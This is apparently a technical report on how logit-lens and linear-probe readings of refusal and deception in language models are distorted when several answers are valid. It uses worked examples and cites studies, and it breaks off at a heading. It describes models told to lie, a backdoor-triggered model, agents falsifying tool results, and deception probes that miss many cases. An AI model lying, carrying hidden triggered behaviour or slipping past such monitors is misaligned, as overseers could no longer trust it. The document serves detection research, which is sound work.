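# Logit-lens and probe readings of refusal and deception when several answers are valid

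## How layer readings are made, and what would count as a decision

Chat models sometimes decline a request, and under some prompts they give false answers to questions they can answer correctly. A well-made lie looks like a true answer, so researchers look inside the network for the point where a refusal or a lie forms. They mostly use the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activity into a prediction of the next word, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that sort the same activity into classes such as "honest" and "deceptive". Both readings can also shift with the number of acceptable answers, which has nothing to do with refusing or lying.

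In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to lie in one word about the capital of Australia. The only true answer is Canberra, but many lies are possible, and Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and New York all appeared in the model's layers. Suppose an honest run gives Canberra a probability of 90%, and a lying run gives Sydney, Melbourne and Perth 30% each. The model is as likely to lie in the second run as it was to tell the truth in the first, but the probability of its most likely word has dropped from 90% to 30%. Anyone who tracks only the most likely word will mistake this drop for hesitation.

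### From the prompt to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version represents each position in the text as a vector of 1,600 numbers.

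That vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms each position separately. The stream after any layer is the input token's vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

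Chat software wraps each message in a template of control tokens. One token closes the user's turn, and a few more mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens. Since the template is the same for every prompt, researchers can compare a harmful request with a harmless one at the same position. At the earlier template positions, though, the correct next token is another part of the template. In the Australia run, Huan and colleagues found candidate lies in the middle layers at one such position, but the last layer switched to the word "assistant", as the template requires. So a city name read at that position cannot be a forecast of the next token.

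### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in a post about GPT-2 with the title *interpreting GPT*. At the end of a normal run, the model normalises the last layer's vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which holds one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score (a logit), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same operation to an earlier layer:

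p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

At the last layer, this formula is the model's own output step, so the reading matches the output exactly. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a study of models that take in sound and images as well as text, projected the stored last-layer vectors and recovered the models' scores for six answer options without error. This check takes little compute and tests whether the lens code is right.

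The match may not hold at earlier layers. The last vector equals h_ℓ plus all the updates that later layers add, and the lens sets those updates to zero. Nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could perform GPT-2's computation but rotate the vectors at every layer. It would lose no information, but its lens readings would be gibberish. On Nostalgebraist's account, the lens works on real models because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and because training favours many small changes over a few large ones. Both tend to keep the layers in roughly the same coordinates.

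On GPT-2, the logit lens usually gave nonsense at first, then shallow guesses, then better ones. After the fragment "an aut", some middle layers favoured "oreceptor" and later ones favoured "oregressive". The method worked less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers.

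### Lens bias and the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues also found a subtler fault, which they call bias. Averaged over many positions of ordinary text, an unbiased lens would give each token the same probability as the model's real output does. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities differed from the output's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

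Readers could easily mistake a bias of that size for a finding about refusal. If the lens overrates a token that often opens refusals, such as "I", the model will seem to lean towards refusal in the middle layers even on harmless prompts.

The tuned lens corrects for this with a small trained adjustment at each layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ represents the average of the updates that the plain lens leaves out. The matrix A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ to those of the last layer, because the two differ more as the layers get further apart. Training adjusts both to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. Because the targets are the model's outputs rather than the right answers, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. In tests on models of up to 20 billion parameters, the lens was less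 biased than the plain lens and predicted text better. It also transfers reasonably well to a chat-trained version of the same model. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B did about as well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, at least on a set of assistant conversations.

Because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, it can show an answer before the model has computed it. Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the plain lens does. An early tuned-lens reading of "refusal" may only mean that a refusal is predictable from that layer, before later layers have produced it.

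The Jacobian lens, a newer variant of the logit lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), estimates how a layer's vector would affect the model's current and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. It shows which words a layer makes the model more likely to produce at some point, so its readings are not comparable with next-token probabilities.

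### Linear probes

To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, save the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and look for a direction that separates the labels. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, set out the two commonest recipes. The difference of means takes the average vector over deceptive responses and subtracts the average over truthful ones:

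w = μ_deceptive − μ_truthful

The score of a new response is the product w · h, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The refusal direction, common in work on refusal, comes from the same subtraction, applied to prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. Logistic regression instead fits the weights w and an offset b so that σ(w · h + b), a number between 0 and 1, matches the labels as closely as possible.

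The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score far below 0.5 means that the probe has found a real difference but ranks the cases in reverse. Moustafa and colleagues saw this when testing probes on a model that falsely denied knowing hazardous facts. A logistic probe trained on other material scored 0.14 at one depth and 0.13 at another. Probes trained within that dataset reached 0.94 and 0.95, but they read the model after a follow-up question about deception, so the scores are not fully comparable.

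A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on AI agents that falsified things while using software tools, and got an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

### What each tool picks up

The logit lens uses directions from the model's unembedding matrix, W_U. Each row of W_U is the direction that raises one token's output score, and the lens measures how far a layer's vector already points along it. A probe's direction is instead fitted to labeled examples, so it can reflect any difference between the two groups.

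There may be many such differences. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, erased the direction it found, and repeated the process. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. Researchers built a detector from a handful of exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The detector identified the triggered runs with an AUROC above 99%. The researchers attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would separate them.

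The logit lens and linear probes can also disagree. In three of the models in *Senses Wide Shut*, the plain logit lens showed almost nothing at any layer, while linear probes decoded the same signal with 83–99% accuracy. So when the lens shows nothing, that is poor evidence that the information is missing.

In the Australia example, the division of probability enters a lens reading directly, because the lens deals in token probabilities. It can enter a probe through the labels. If every lying example in the training set has several acceptable answers and every honest one has a single answer, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the number of answers. (It could also do so by detecting the word "lie" in the prompt.)

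### Present, leaning, settled

The usual figure plots a lens probability or a probe score against depth, and the curve rises somewhere in the middle layers. Readers tend to draw three conclusions from this rise, each of which needs its own evidence: the information is present, the layer favours an output, and the model has settled on a kind of response.

A probe that beats sensible controls is evidence that a layer contains the probed information. The model may not use that information, since a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses, to be tested by changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour.

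A lens reading supports the claim that a layer leans toward an answer, subject to the caveats about bias above. These leanings often do not last. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top guess was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, and almost 80% of those guesses had changed by the last layer.

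A lean can also reverse much deeper in the network. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification tasks preceded by worked examples with wrong labels. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy averaged 37.4% over fourteen tasks. It rose to 47.7% when the researchers switched off everything after layer 16. The middle layers leaned towards the right answers more often than the full model did, and a reading that stopped at layer 16 would have missed the reversal.

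To say that a model has settled on a kind of response, one has to show that later layers don't change the kind, even if they change the wording. Gupta and colleagues come close to showing this for ordinary questions. Pythia-6.9B first moved the letters A to D to the top of its ranking on multiple-choice items, and only later chose among them. They then copied the activation from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice item. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they copied it past a transition point, the model answered "positive" or "negative", so the kind of answer was already fixed there, before the model had chosen between the options.

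Commitment depth, the layer from which a reading favours the eventual output and no longer changes, depends on what the reading tracks. In the same run of the same model, the kind of answer settles earlier than the top token, which settles when the model picks a letter.

### Refusals, lies and decision signals

A refusal is a reply that declines the request. The same refusal may begin with "I can't", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", so no single token represents it.

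A lie is a false answer from a model that can give the true one when asked plainly. This definition excludes honest mistakes, so researchers must ask the plain question first. Huan and colleagues distinguish lying from hallucination in the same way, but their basic formula is looser. They add up the probabilities of all correct answers and, for a model with a reason to lie, count the remaining probability as lying. That remainder includes refusals and gibberish, so they use a graded score instead in experiments that disturb the model.

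A "decision" here is a state of the network from which one kind of response will follow, and the word implies nothing about awareness. A decision signal is an internal quantity that marks this state. It must meet three conditions: it separates the kinds of response, it still separates them when both sides have the same number of acceptable answers, and changing it changes the response. The definition of a "feature" in Barez and colleagues already requires a quantity to be both predictive and causally relevant. The Australia example shows why the second condition, the control for the number of answers, is also needed. A lens plot or a probe score alone can meet at most the first two conditions. Even a quantity that meets all three may not be the only one that does. The survey notes that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may be one of several structures that do so.

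## What several valid answers do to the numbers

Most refusals and many lies can begin in several ways. The tokens that could begin an acceptable response of one kind form a valid-answer set, and their total probability is the set mass. When software samples tokens in proportion to their probability, the set mass is the chance that the reply starts with a token from the set. The spread, which is how the mass is divided among those tokens, does not affect this chance, but it changes most of the numbers that researchers read from a layer.

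### One refusal, one wording or three

In two invented outputs, refusal tokens have a total probability of 0.9 and a single compliance token, "Sure", has the other 0.1. The concentrated output puts the whole 0.9 on "Sorry", while the spread output gives 0.3 each to "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Apologies".

| Reading | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal mass | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.90 | 0.30 |
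| Rank of "Sorry" | 1 | three-way tie for 1 |
| Margin (top refusal logit minus top compliance logit) | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Entropy | 0.47 bits | 1.90 bits |

The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two top probabilities, so it falls from ln(0.9/0.1) to ln(0.3/0.1). An even split over n tokens always lowers the margin by ln n.

Rank is more reliable than probability when several answers are valid. *LLM Microscope* (2025), which predicts from a model's internals whether its answer is correct, uses the output token's rank as one of its inputs because in an ambiguous context a token can rank first with a probability of only 0.01. But rank can also mislead if probability is spread across enough tokens. If ten refusal tokens had 0.09 each, all of them would rank below "Sure" at 0.10. The model would still refuse nine times in ten under ordinary sampling, but under greedy decoding,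 which always picks the top token, it would open with "Sure" every time. The top token therefore predicts greedy output well but is a poor measure of the total probability of refusal.

### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how widely a distribution is dispersed: each token contributes p · log2(1/p) bits. If non-overlapping sets cover the whole vocabulary, the total splits exactly into two parts:

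H(token) = H(set) + Σ_k m_k · H(token within set k)

Here m_k is the mass of set k, and H(set) is the entropy of the masses alone. The entropy within a set uses that set's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The formula is the standard chain rule for entropy. In the example, H(set) is 0.47 bits in both outputs. The three wordings add 0.9 × log2(3), or 1.43 bits, which is the whole rise from 0.47 to 1.90.

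Only H(set) measures indecision between refusing and complying. A model that puts probability 0.5 on "Sorry" and 0.5 on "Sure" has a total entropy of 1 bit, and so does a model that is certain to refuse but has two equally likely ways to start. These two cases look the same in a plot of total entropy by layer.

The same problem arises in other settings. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that uncertainty between equally good phrasings raises token entropy, just as uncertainty about the answer does. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, splits the entropy of correct solutions to a problem into two terms, one for the variety of strategies and one for the variety of ways to write out a given strategy. It warns that total entropy may fall because the model is making fewer errors or because it is losing correct strategies.

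### A false flip

Spread can also make a model seem to change its mind. Suppose that at layer 20 the lens gives the true answer a logit of 2 and each of five lies a logit of 1, and that no other token matters. The truth is the top token with a probability of 0.35, but the lies together hold 0.65. By layer 24, one of the lies has risen to 2.5 and nothing else has moved. (These figures are again invented.)

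| Reading | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Top token | the truth, at 0.35 | a lie, at 0.40 |
| Mass of the lies | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Top lie logit minus truth logit | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Log-odds of all lies against the truth | +0.61 | +1.14 |

A plot of the top token suggests that the model favored the truth until layer 24 and then switched to lying. But by set mass, which adds up the probability of all the valid answers of each kind, lies were already ahead of the truth at layer 20. Most of the change between those layers was probability shifting among different lies, so the top token puts the commitment depth at least four layers too late.

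If the truth's logit is higher by d than that of each of n equally likely lies, the lies together are more probable than the truth when n exceeds e^d. When d is 1, three lies are enough.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks, scored multiple-choice answers from the first output token and pooled equivalent tokens such as "A" and "a". In many instances the pooling changed the top answer, because "B" could be the most likely single token while "A" and "a" together were more likely than "B" and "b" together. The paper describes its pooling as a sum of logits, although its example adds probabilities. Only adding probabilities gives the total probability of a set of tokens, because adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities.

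### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their test questions, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option for what he should use is "Whirlpool bath". A language model also gives probability to "Bathtub", which is not on the list, and this leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the other option is written "U.S. of A.". Scoring by the probability of one string favours answers with few paraphrases. By the same logic, it makes a truth with one wording look stronger than it should relative to a lie that can be worded in many ways.

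Their remedy divides each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". For the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on the CommonsenseQA test from 61.0% to 66.7% but lowered it on the easier ARC science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%. The division corrects for wordings that are rare everywhere, but not for probability that the prompt itself spreads across several answers. If a request to lie moves the model from one likely lie to three, each lie's ratio still drops by a factor of three.

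Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the competition can be ignored. They add up the probabilities of the listed answers. Everything left over might belong to unlisted synonyms, so the leftover is an upper limit on the competition. It cannot change the prediction when

1 − (mass on listed answers) < P(best listed answer) − P(second-best listed answer)

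Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all went to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45. In one study, when the prompt included the options and two worked examples, competition between synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-tuned models. Raising the total probability of the options did not always improve accuracy, and for OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie accuracy fell substantially.

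The condition also applies to lens readings. At layer 20 of the false flip, a researcher who tracks only the truth (0.35) and one lie (0.13) leaves 0.52 of the probability unlisted. That exceeds the lead of 0.22, so the unlisted answers could reverse the verdict, and here they do. In the spread refusal, tracking only "Sorry" (0.3) and "Sure" (0.1) also fails the condition, because 0.6 is unlisted and the lead is 0.2. The verdict is still right in that case, because the unlisted probability belongs to other refusals. A reading that fails the condition is therefore not necessarily wrong, but it needs larger sets of tracked answers.

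### Summing favours large sets

The obvious fix is to add up each set's probabilities and take the log-odds. This measures how likely each kind of opening is, provided the sets are complete and every token belongs to one kind, but it also biases the result towards the longer list. Suppose a researcher lists 3 refusal tokens and 30 compliance tokens, and a layer gives all 33 the same logit. The log-odds of refusal are then ln(3/30), or −2.3. At the last layer, that figure would correctly describe the sampling odds, but at an early layer, where the logits may be little more than noise, the apparent lean towards compliance comes from the length of the lists.

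Looking only at changes between layers removes this constant, but it gives a change in one token's logit more weight in the smaller set. If all logits start equal, raising the logit of one of the 3 refusal tokens by 1 raises the log of the refusal sum by 0.45, about eight times the 0.06 increase in the log of the compliance sum when one of the 30 compliance tokens rises by the same amount. Lists of equal length avoid both problems at the start, but not once the spread of logits within one list has changed.

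Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use a score of this kind at every layer:

RES = log Σ_refusal exp(z) − log Σ_compliance exp(z)

Here z is a token's lens logit. The method measures how much each attention or MLP update changes the score, then subtracts the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones. A layer that raises refusal words equally on every prompt therefore scores zero. The measurement was also repeated with 16 matched control vocabularies, to detect modules that strongly raise any list of words. In chat-tuned models, the MLPs contributed 4.20 times as much towards refusal as towards the typical control list, compared with 1.10 times in the base models. List length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

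*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) sums the probabilities of whole refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and the Swahili "Samahani". It notes that this sum favours short phrases, because each extra token multiplies a phrase's probability by a number below 1. To compare languages, it therefore takes the single best phrase and divides its log-probability by its length. Summing also double-counts replies when one phrase begins another, because the probability of "I'm sorry" already includes every reply that starts "I'm sorry, but".

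### Openings that refusals and answers share

Some tokens don't belong to one set. "I" begins "I can't help with that" and also "I'd be happy to". The chance of a refusal is then a weighted sum,

P(refusal) = Σ_t p(t) · r(t)

where r(t) is the share of replies starting with t that turn out to be refusals. Say "I" has a probability of 0.6, "Sorry" 0.1 and "Sure" 0.3, and that "Sorry" always leads to a refusal and "Sure" never does. If 90% of the replies that start with "I" refuse, the chance of refusal is 0.64. If 10% do, it is 0.16. The first-token distribution is identical in both cases.

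How reliably an opening "I" marks a refusal depends on the model and the prompts. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and "I" opened 99.5% of the refusals and 1.7% of the other replies. "I" was a good marker there, but because the other replies were about nine times as numerous, roughly 13% of the replies starting with "I" were not refusals. That share could be much higher on prompts that invite first-person answers.

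A longer opening phrase is less ambiguous but misses more refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the log-probability of "I can't". The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals, and the score separated refusals from other replies with an AUROC of only 0.764.

One can also read the next position. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) does this for the answers "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree", which share their first token, by multiplying that token's probability by the probability of the word that follows. For a refusal, this means appending "I" to the prompt and running the model again, because the lens at the original position gives a distribution for only one token, not for what would come after "I".

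### The strongest token on each side

Instead of summing, researchers can compare the strongest token in each set. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, do this for models that should admit they don't know an answer. (This differs from refusing a harmful request.) Their commit-abstain margin is

Δ = max_commit z − max_abstain z

The abstention set has 17 tokens, among them "I", "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient", and the commitment set is the rest of the vocabulary. A positive margin predicts a substantive answer. Across ten models and three collections of questions, the sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases on average. Most of the mismatches were replies that began to answer and then abstained.

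The researchers used greedy decoding, so the sign of Δ only records which set the first token came from. The 97.6% agreement shows that the first token nearly always indicates the kind of reply, but not that the margin tracks the total probability of abstaining. Any measure based on a maximum can miss that total when it is spread over several tokens, as in the false flip.

Taking the maximum avoids the constant offset of a sum, because equal logits give a margin of zero however long the lists are. Adding rare tokens also has little effect. When Nguyen and colleagues enlarged the abstention set to 24 and then 36 tokens, the AUROC in their ablation test moved by at most 0.008. But noisy logits still favor a large set, since more draws tend to produce a higher maximum. If the logits were independent normal noise, the highest of 17 would on average lie about 1.8 standard deviations above the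 mean, and the highest of 100,000 about 4.4. Real logits are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the bias. The bias would matter most if someone applied the margin to early layers.

Nguyen and colleagues also searched for the components behind the margin by amplifying and suppressing them, keeping the two top tokens fixed at the unmodified model's. A change that moved probability from "I" to "Unfortunately" would then count as less abstention, even though the model would abstain as often as before.

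### The two-token ratio

A still narrower reading follows one token on each side. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, wrote 300 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer, and defined at every layer

κ = exp(z_correct) / (exp(z_correct) + exp(z_incorrect))

A κ of 0.5 means no preference. When Marín appended the incorrect token to the question and read the layers at that token's position, average κ fell as low as 0.08 in three of the six models with usable results, a preference of about 11.5 to 1 for the incorrect token. Marín acknowledges that the model may be conforming to the appended token, and that ruling this out would require a control with random tokens. This explanation is plausible because the layers were read at the appended token's position, and Belrose and colleagues found that in some models the plain logit lens often returns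 the input token.

The ratio κ depends only on the difference between two logits, so it ignores the probability on all other tokens. This is useful when those tokens are irrelevant but misleading when they are also valid answers. If the truth and a single lie each have probability 0.5, κ is 0.5. If the lie's share is split evenly among five lies, each has 0.1 and κ against any one of them is 0.83. This looks like a firm preference for the truth, although lying is still as likely as telling the truth. In the false flip, κ falls from 0.73 to 0.38 if the researcher picked the lie that rises, and stays at 0.73 if they picked any other.

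Choices like these can change a published result. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recomputed one criterion for 21 experimental conditions in several ways, using the same answer likelihoods each time. The criterion held in 19 conditions under the main reading, in 15 when each answer's score was its share of the listed answers' probability, and in 11 when only the top answer counted.

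### The whole vocabulary or only the listed answers

Researchers must also choose between a full-vocabulary reading, which uses the lens's probabilities unchanged, and a restricted reading, which keeps only the listed answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) applied both readings to three chat models that had to label news articles as real or fake by choosing A or B. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. At the last layer, the two readings agreed to within about 0.05 on every large effect. The small effect of rewriting articles in a sober style changed sign between readings in some cases, such as from −0.016 to +0.007, and they based no claim on its direction. In the middle layers, the full-vocabulary top token was often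 an ordinary word, so its probability did not show whether the model preferred A or B.

Restricting the reading solves that problem but can make a tiny difference in probability look like a strong preference. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives an illustrative distribution in which "The" has a probability of 0.9 and the labels A to D have 0.01 each. Rescaled, each label gets 25%. If "A" had 0.02 instead, it would get 40%, even though its original probability would be only one percentage point higher and most of the probability would still be on "The". A restricted curve is therefore hard to interpret without the labels' total probability before rescaling.

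*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports "coverage", the summed probability of valid answers among the five most likely tokens, and sets aside readings below 0.90. The paper notes that models with widely spread answers may fall below this threshold. With ten valid answers at 0.1 each, coverage would be only 0.5, even though every possible output is valid. This kind of filter removes spread-out cases more often than concentrated ones, so if lies have more wordings than truths, it removes lies more often than truths. Computing coverage over the full vocabulary avoids this problem.

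### How confidence can become a probe direction

An idealised example, invented for this report, shows how spreading probability over several valid answers can affect a linear probe, even though the probe doesn't use token probabilities. The example has a vocabulary of 100 answer tokens, whose output directions u_1 to u_100 are perpendicular and of length 1, and it omits the normalisation step. A layer's vector is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its token's logit. Honest prompts have one valid answer with a probability of 0.9, while lying prompts have three with a probability of 0.3 each. All other tokens have a logit of 0. Within each group, every token is a valid answer equally often over many questions.

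To reach 0.9 against 99 other tokens, the single honest answer needs a logit of 6.8. Each of the three lies needs 5.7 to reach 0.3. Averaging over questions blurs the individual answers, and both group means point along the same direction, the sum of all the u's. The lying mean is longer, because three raised logits add up to 17.0 and one adds up to 6.8. The difference of means is therefore

w ∝ u_1 + u_2 + … + u_100

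Every honest vector scores 6.8 along the direction w, and every lying vector scores 17.0, so a threshold of 12 separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But w measures how many answers the layer has raised and how far, not truth or falsehood. Rescaling every vector to length 1, which is roughly what a model's normalisation does, changes the scores to 1 and 1.73, so the two groups remain separate.

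The probe's shortcut fails on new cases. A request to name any primary colour has several true answers, so an honest reply would score 17.0 and the probe would classify it as a lie. A lie in answer to a yes-or-no question has only one possible wording, so it would score 6.8 and be classified as honest.

In real models, output directions are not perpendicular, and confidence may affect a direction in other ways. Singh and colleagues point to earlier work on "entropy neurons", units near the output that regulate confidence by writing in directions that the output matrix does not respond to. A probe could read such a direction even though it favours no particular word. There is also evidence that a probe can pick up wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to separate admissions of ignorance from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B, and the ten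 tokens its direction favoured most were all versions of "as", a common opening for such admissions. The paper interprets the direction as a late commitment to that opening, not as general self-knowledge. Measurements are needed to establish whether deception probes in real models respond to spread as the idealised one does.

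## Layer readings on ordinary prompts with no lie or refusal

A lens curve from a model that is lying or refusing is hard to interpret without a comparison curve from prompts that give the model no reason to do either. Several studies provide such curves for lists, banned words, letter counts and plain factual mistakes. In these studies, right answers often appear in the middle layers, but other answers outrank them by the final layer.

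### Three right answers to one question

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. To avoid repeating itself, a model could either check what it has already listed and promote only new answers, or promote every answer each time and then suppress the used ones. Once "Beijing" was on the list, it would not rise again in the first case, but would rise and then fall in the second.

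The models wrote their lists by greedy decoding. Yan and Jia kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct:

| Task | Questions | Llama lists kept | Mistral lists kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 (72.6%) | 116 (69.0%) |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 (12.6%) | 206 (9.9%) |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 (14.6%) | 965 (11.0%) |

Strict marking explains some of the low rates. For example, "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the reference list had "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". The filter kept only answers that the model could give correctly, so ignorance can't explain why an answer falls. The main results average the six combinations of model and task with equal weight.

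For each list, Yan and Jia cut the text just before an answer, for example after "1. Beijing 2.", and read the layers at the last token. They didn't apply the lens to the whole residual stream. They applied it separately to what each attention and MLP block adds, using the final layer's normalisation scale throughout. A positive logit means that a block pushes towards a token, and a negative one means that it pushes away. They found this sequence:

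1. In the middle layers, attention raises the token for the subject of the question, such as the country's name. This copies the subject to the position where the model will predict the next answer.
2. From the middle to the later layers, the MLPs raise all three answers, including those already on the list.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention pushes down the answers already on the list. Before the second answer this affects the first one, and before the third answer it affects the first two. The MLPs lower the same answers at about the same depth.
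4. In the last layers, both kinds of block raise the answers again, especially the unused ones.

The models therefore promote all the answers and then suppress the ones they have already given. To find what causes the suppression, Yan and Jia isolated the part of attention's output that comes from the earlier answers. In the final layers, that part had negative logits for those answers. They also blocked attention from the last token to the earlier answers and compared the MLP outputs with and without the block. With access to the earlier answers, the MLPs suppressed them and promoted new ones. So having "Beijing" in the text suppresses a second "Beijing" and also helps promote "Shanghai".

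Suppose that, just before the model gives its second answer, the lens assigns Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou 0.30 each at layer 27, and 0.01, 0.70 and 0.25 at the last layer (invented figures). Beijing's probability drops from 0.30 to 0.01, even though the total for the three correct cities rises from 0.90 to 0.96. If the prompt had asked for a lie, the Beijing curve on its own would look like a model hiding the truth. But a correct answer that rises and then falls is a normal part of making a list, so that pattern alone is not evidence of concealment.

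The set of valid answers also changes from one position to the next. After the model has listed Beijing as a city in China, Beijing is still a true answer but no longer an acceptable next one. A single set of "true answers" for the whole reply would still include it.

Yan and Jia measured each block's contribution separately, so their results don't show how deep the dip would be in an ordinary plot of lens probability. They used one prompt wording for each model and task. They also used the plain logit lens, which they consider less reliable in early layers, though the suppression occurs in late layers.

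### Telling a model not to say a word

Telling a model not to say a word produces a similar curve without any list. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each call for one obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana ran each prompt once unchanged and once with an added instruction not to use that word.

Rana first measured how strongly each prompt favors its word. The measure, a set mass, adds up the probabilities of the word's spellings, with and without capitals or a leading space. It counts only cases where the word ends there, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". Across 40,000 sampled answers under the ban, the model used the banned word 5% of the time when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and 44% of the time when it was 0.8 or more.

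For the lens readings, Rana split the prompts by the model's greedy answer under the ban. Among prompts with an unbanned probability of at least 0.8, the model avoided the word on 465 and used it on 438. The lens followed the word's first token:

| Lens probability of the banned word's first token | Model avoids the word | Model uses the word |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–21, with or without the ban | near 0 | near 0 |
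| Last layer, without the ban | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Last layer, with the ban | 0.22 | 0.86 |

With the ban, the curve for successful avoidance peaks around layer 25 (the layers run from 0 to 27) and then falls, while the curve for failures keeps rising. The runs that follow the ban therefore show the rise and fall that a reader might associate with hiding an answer.

The last layer's MLP can strongly raise the banned word's logit even when the model avoids saying the word. In the successful runs in this group, the MLP added 9.7 logits on average and attention subtracted 1.2. In the failures, the MLP added 12.4 and attention subtracted 0.8.

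Rana also replaced the residual stream at the answer position, one layer at a time, with its value from the run without the ban. In 125 successful cases, this raised the banned word's probability by up to 0.38, with the largest effect at the last layer. In 125 failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15. Replacing any of layers 0 to 17 changed it by less than 0.01. So in this model, the late layers at that position carry the effect of the ban. The study covers only one model, and some of the gap between the final probabilities follows from defining failure as the banned word appearing.

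The first-token reading probably also understates how well the ban worked. In the successful cases, the probability of the whole word fell by 0.90 on average, so at most 0.10 remained. The lens still showed 0.22, probably because other words share the banned word's first token.

One of Rana's checks, comparing failures with successes, applies to any internal signature of a lie or refusal. The model attended more to the banned word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of all failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern alone doesn't explain the failures.

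### Counting letters

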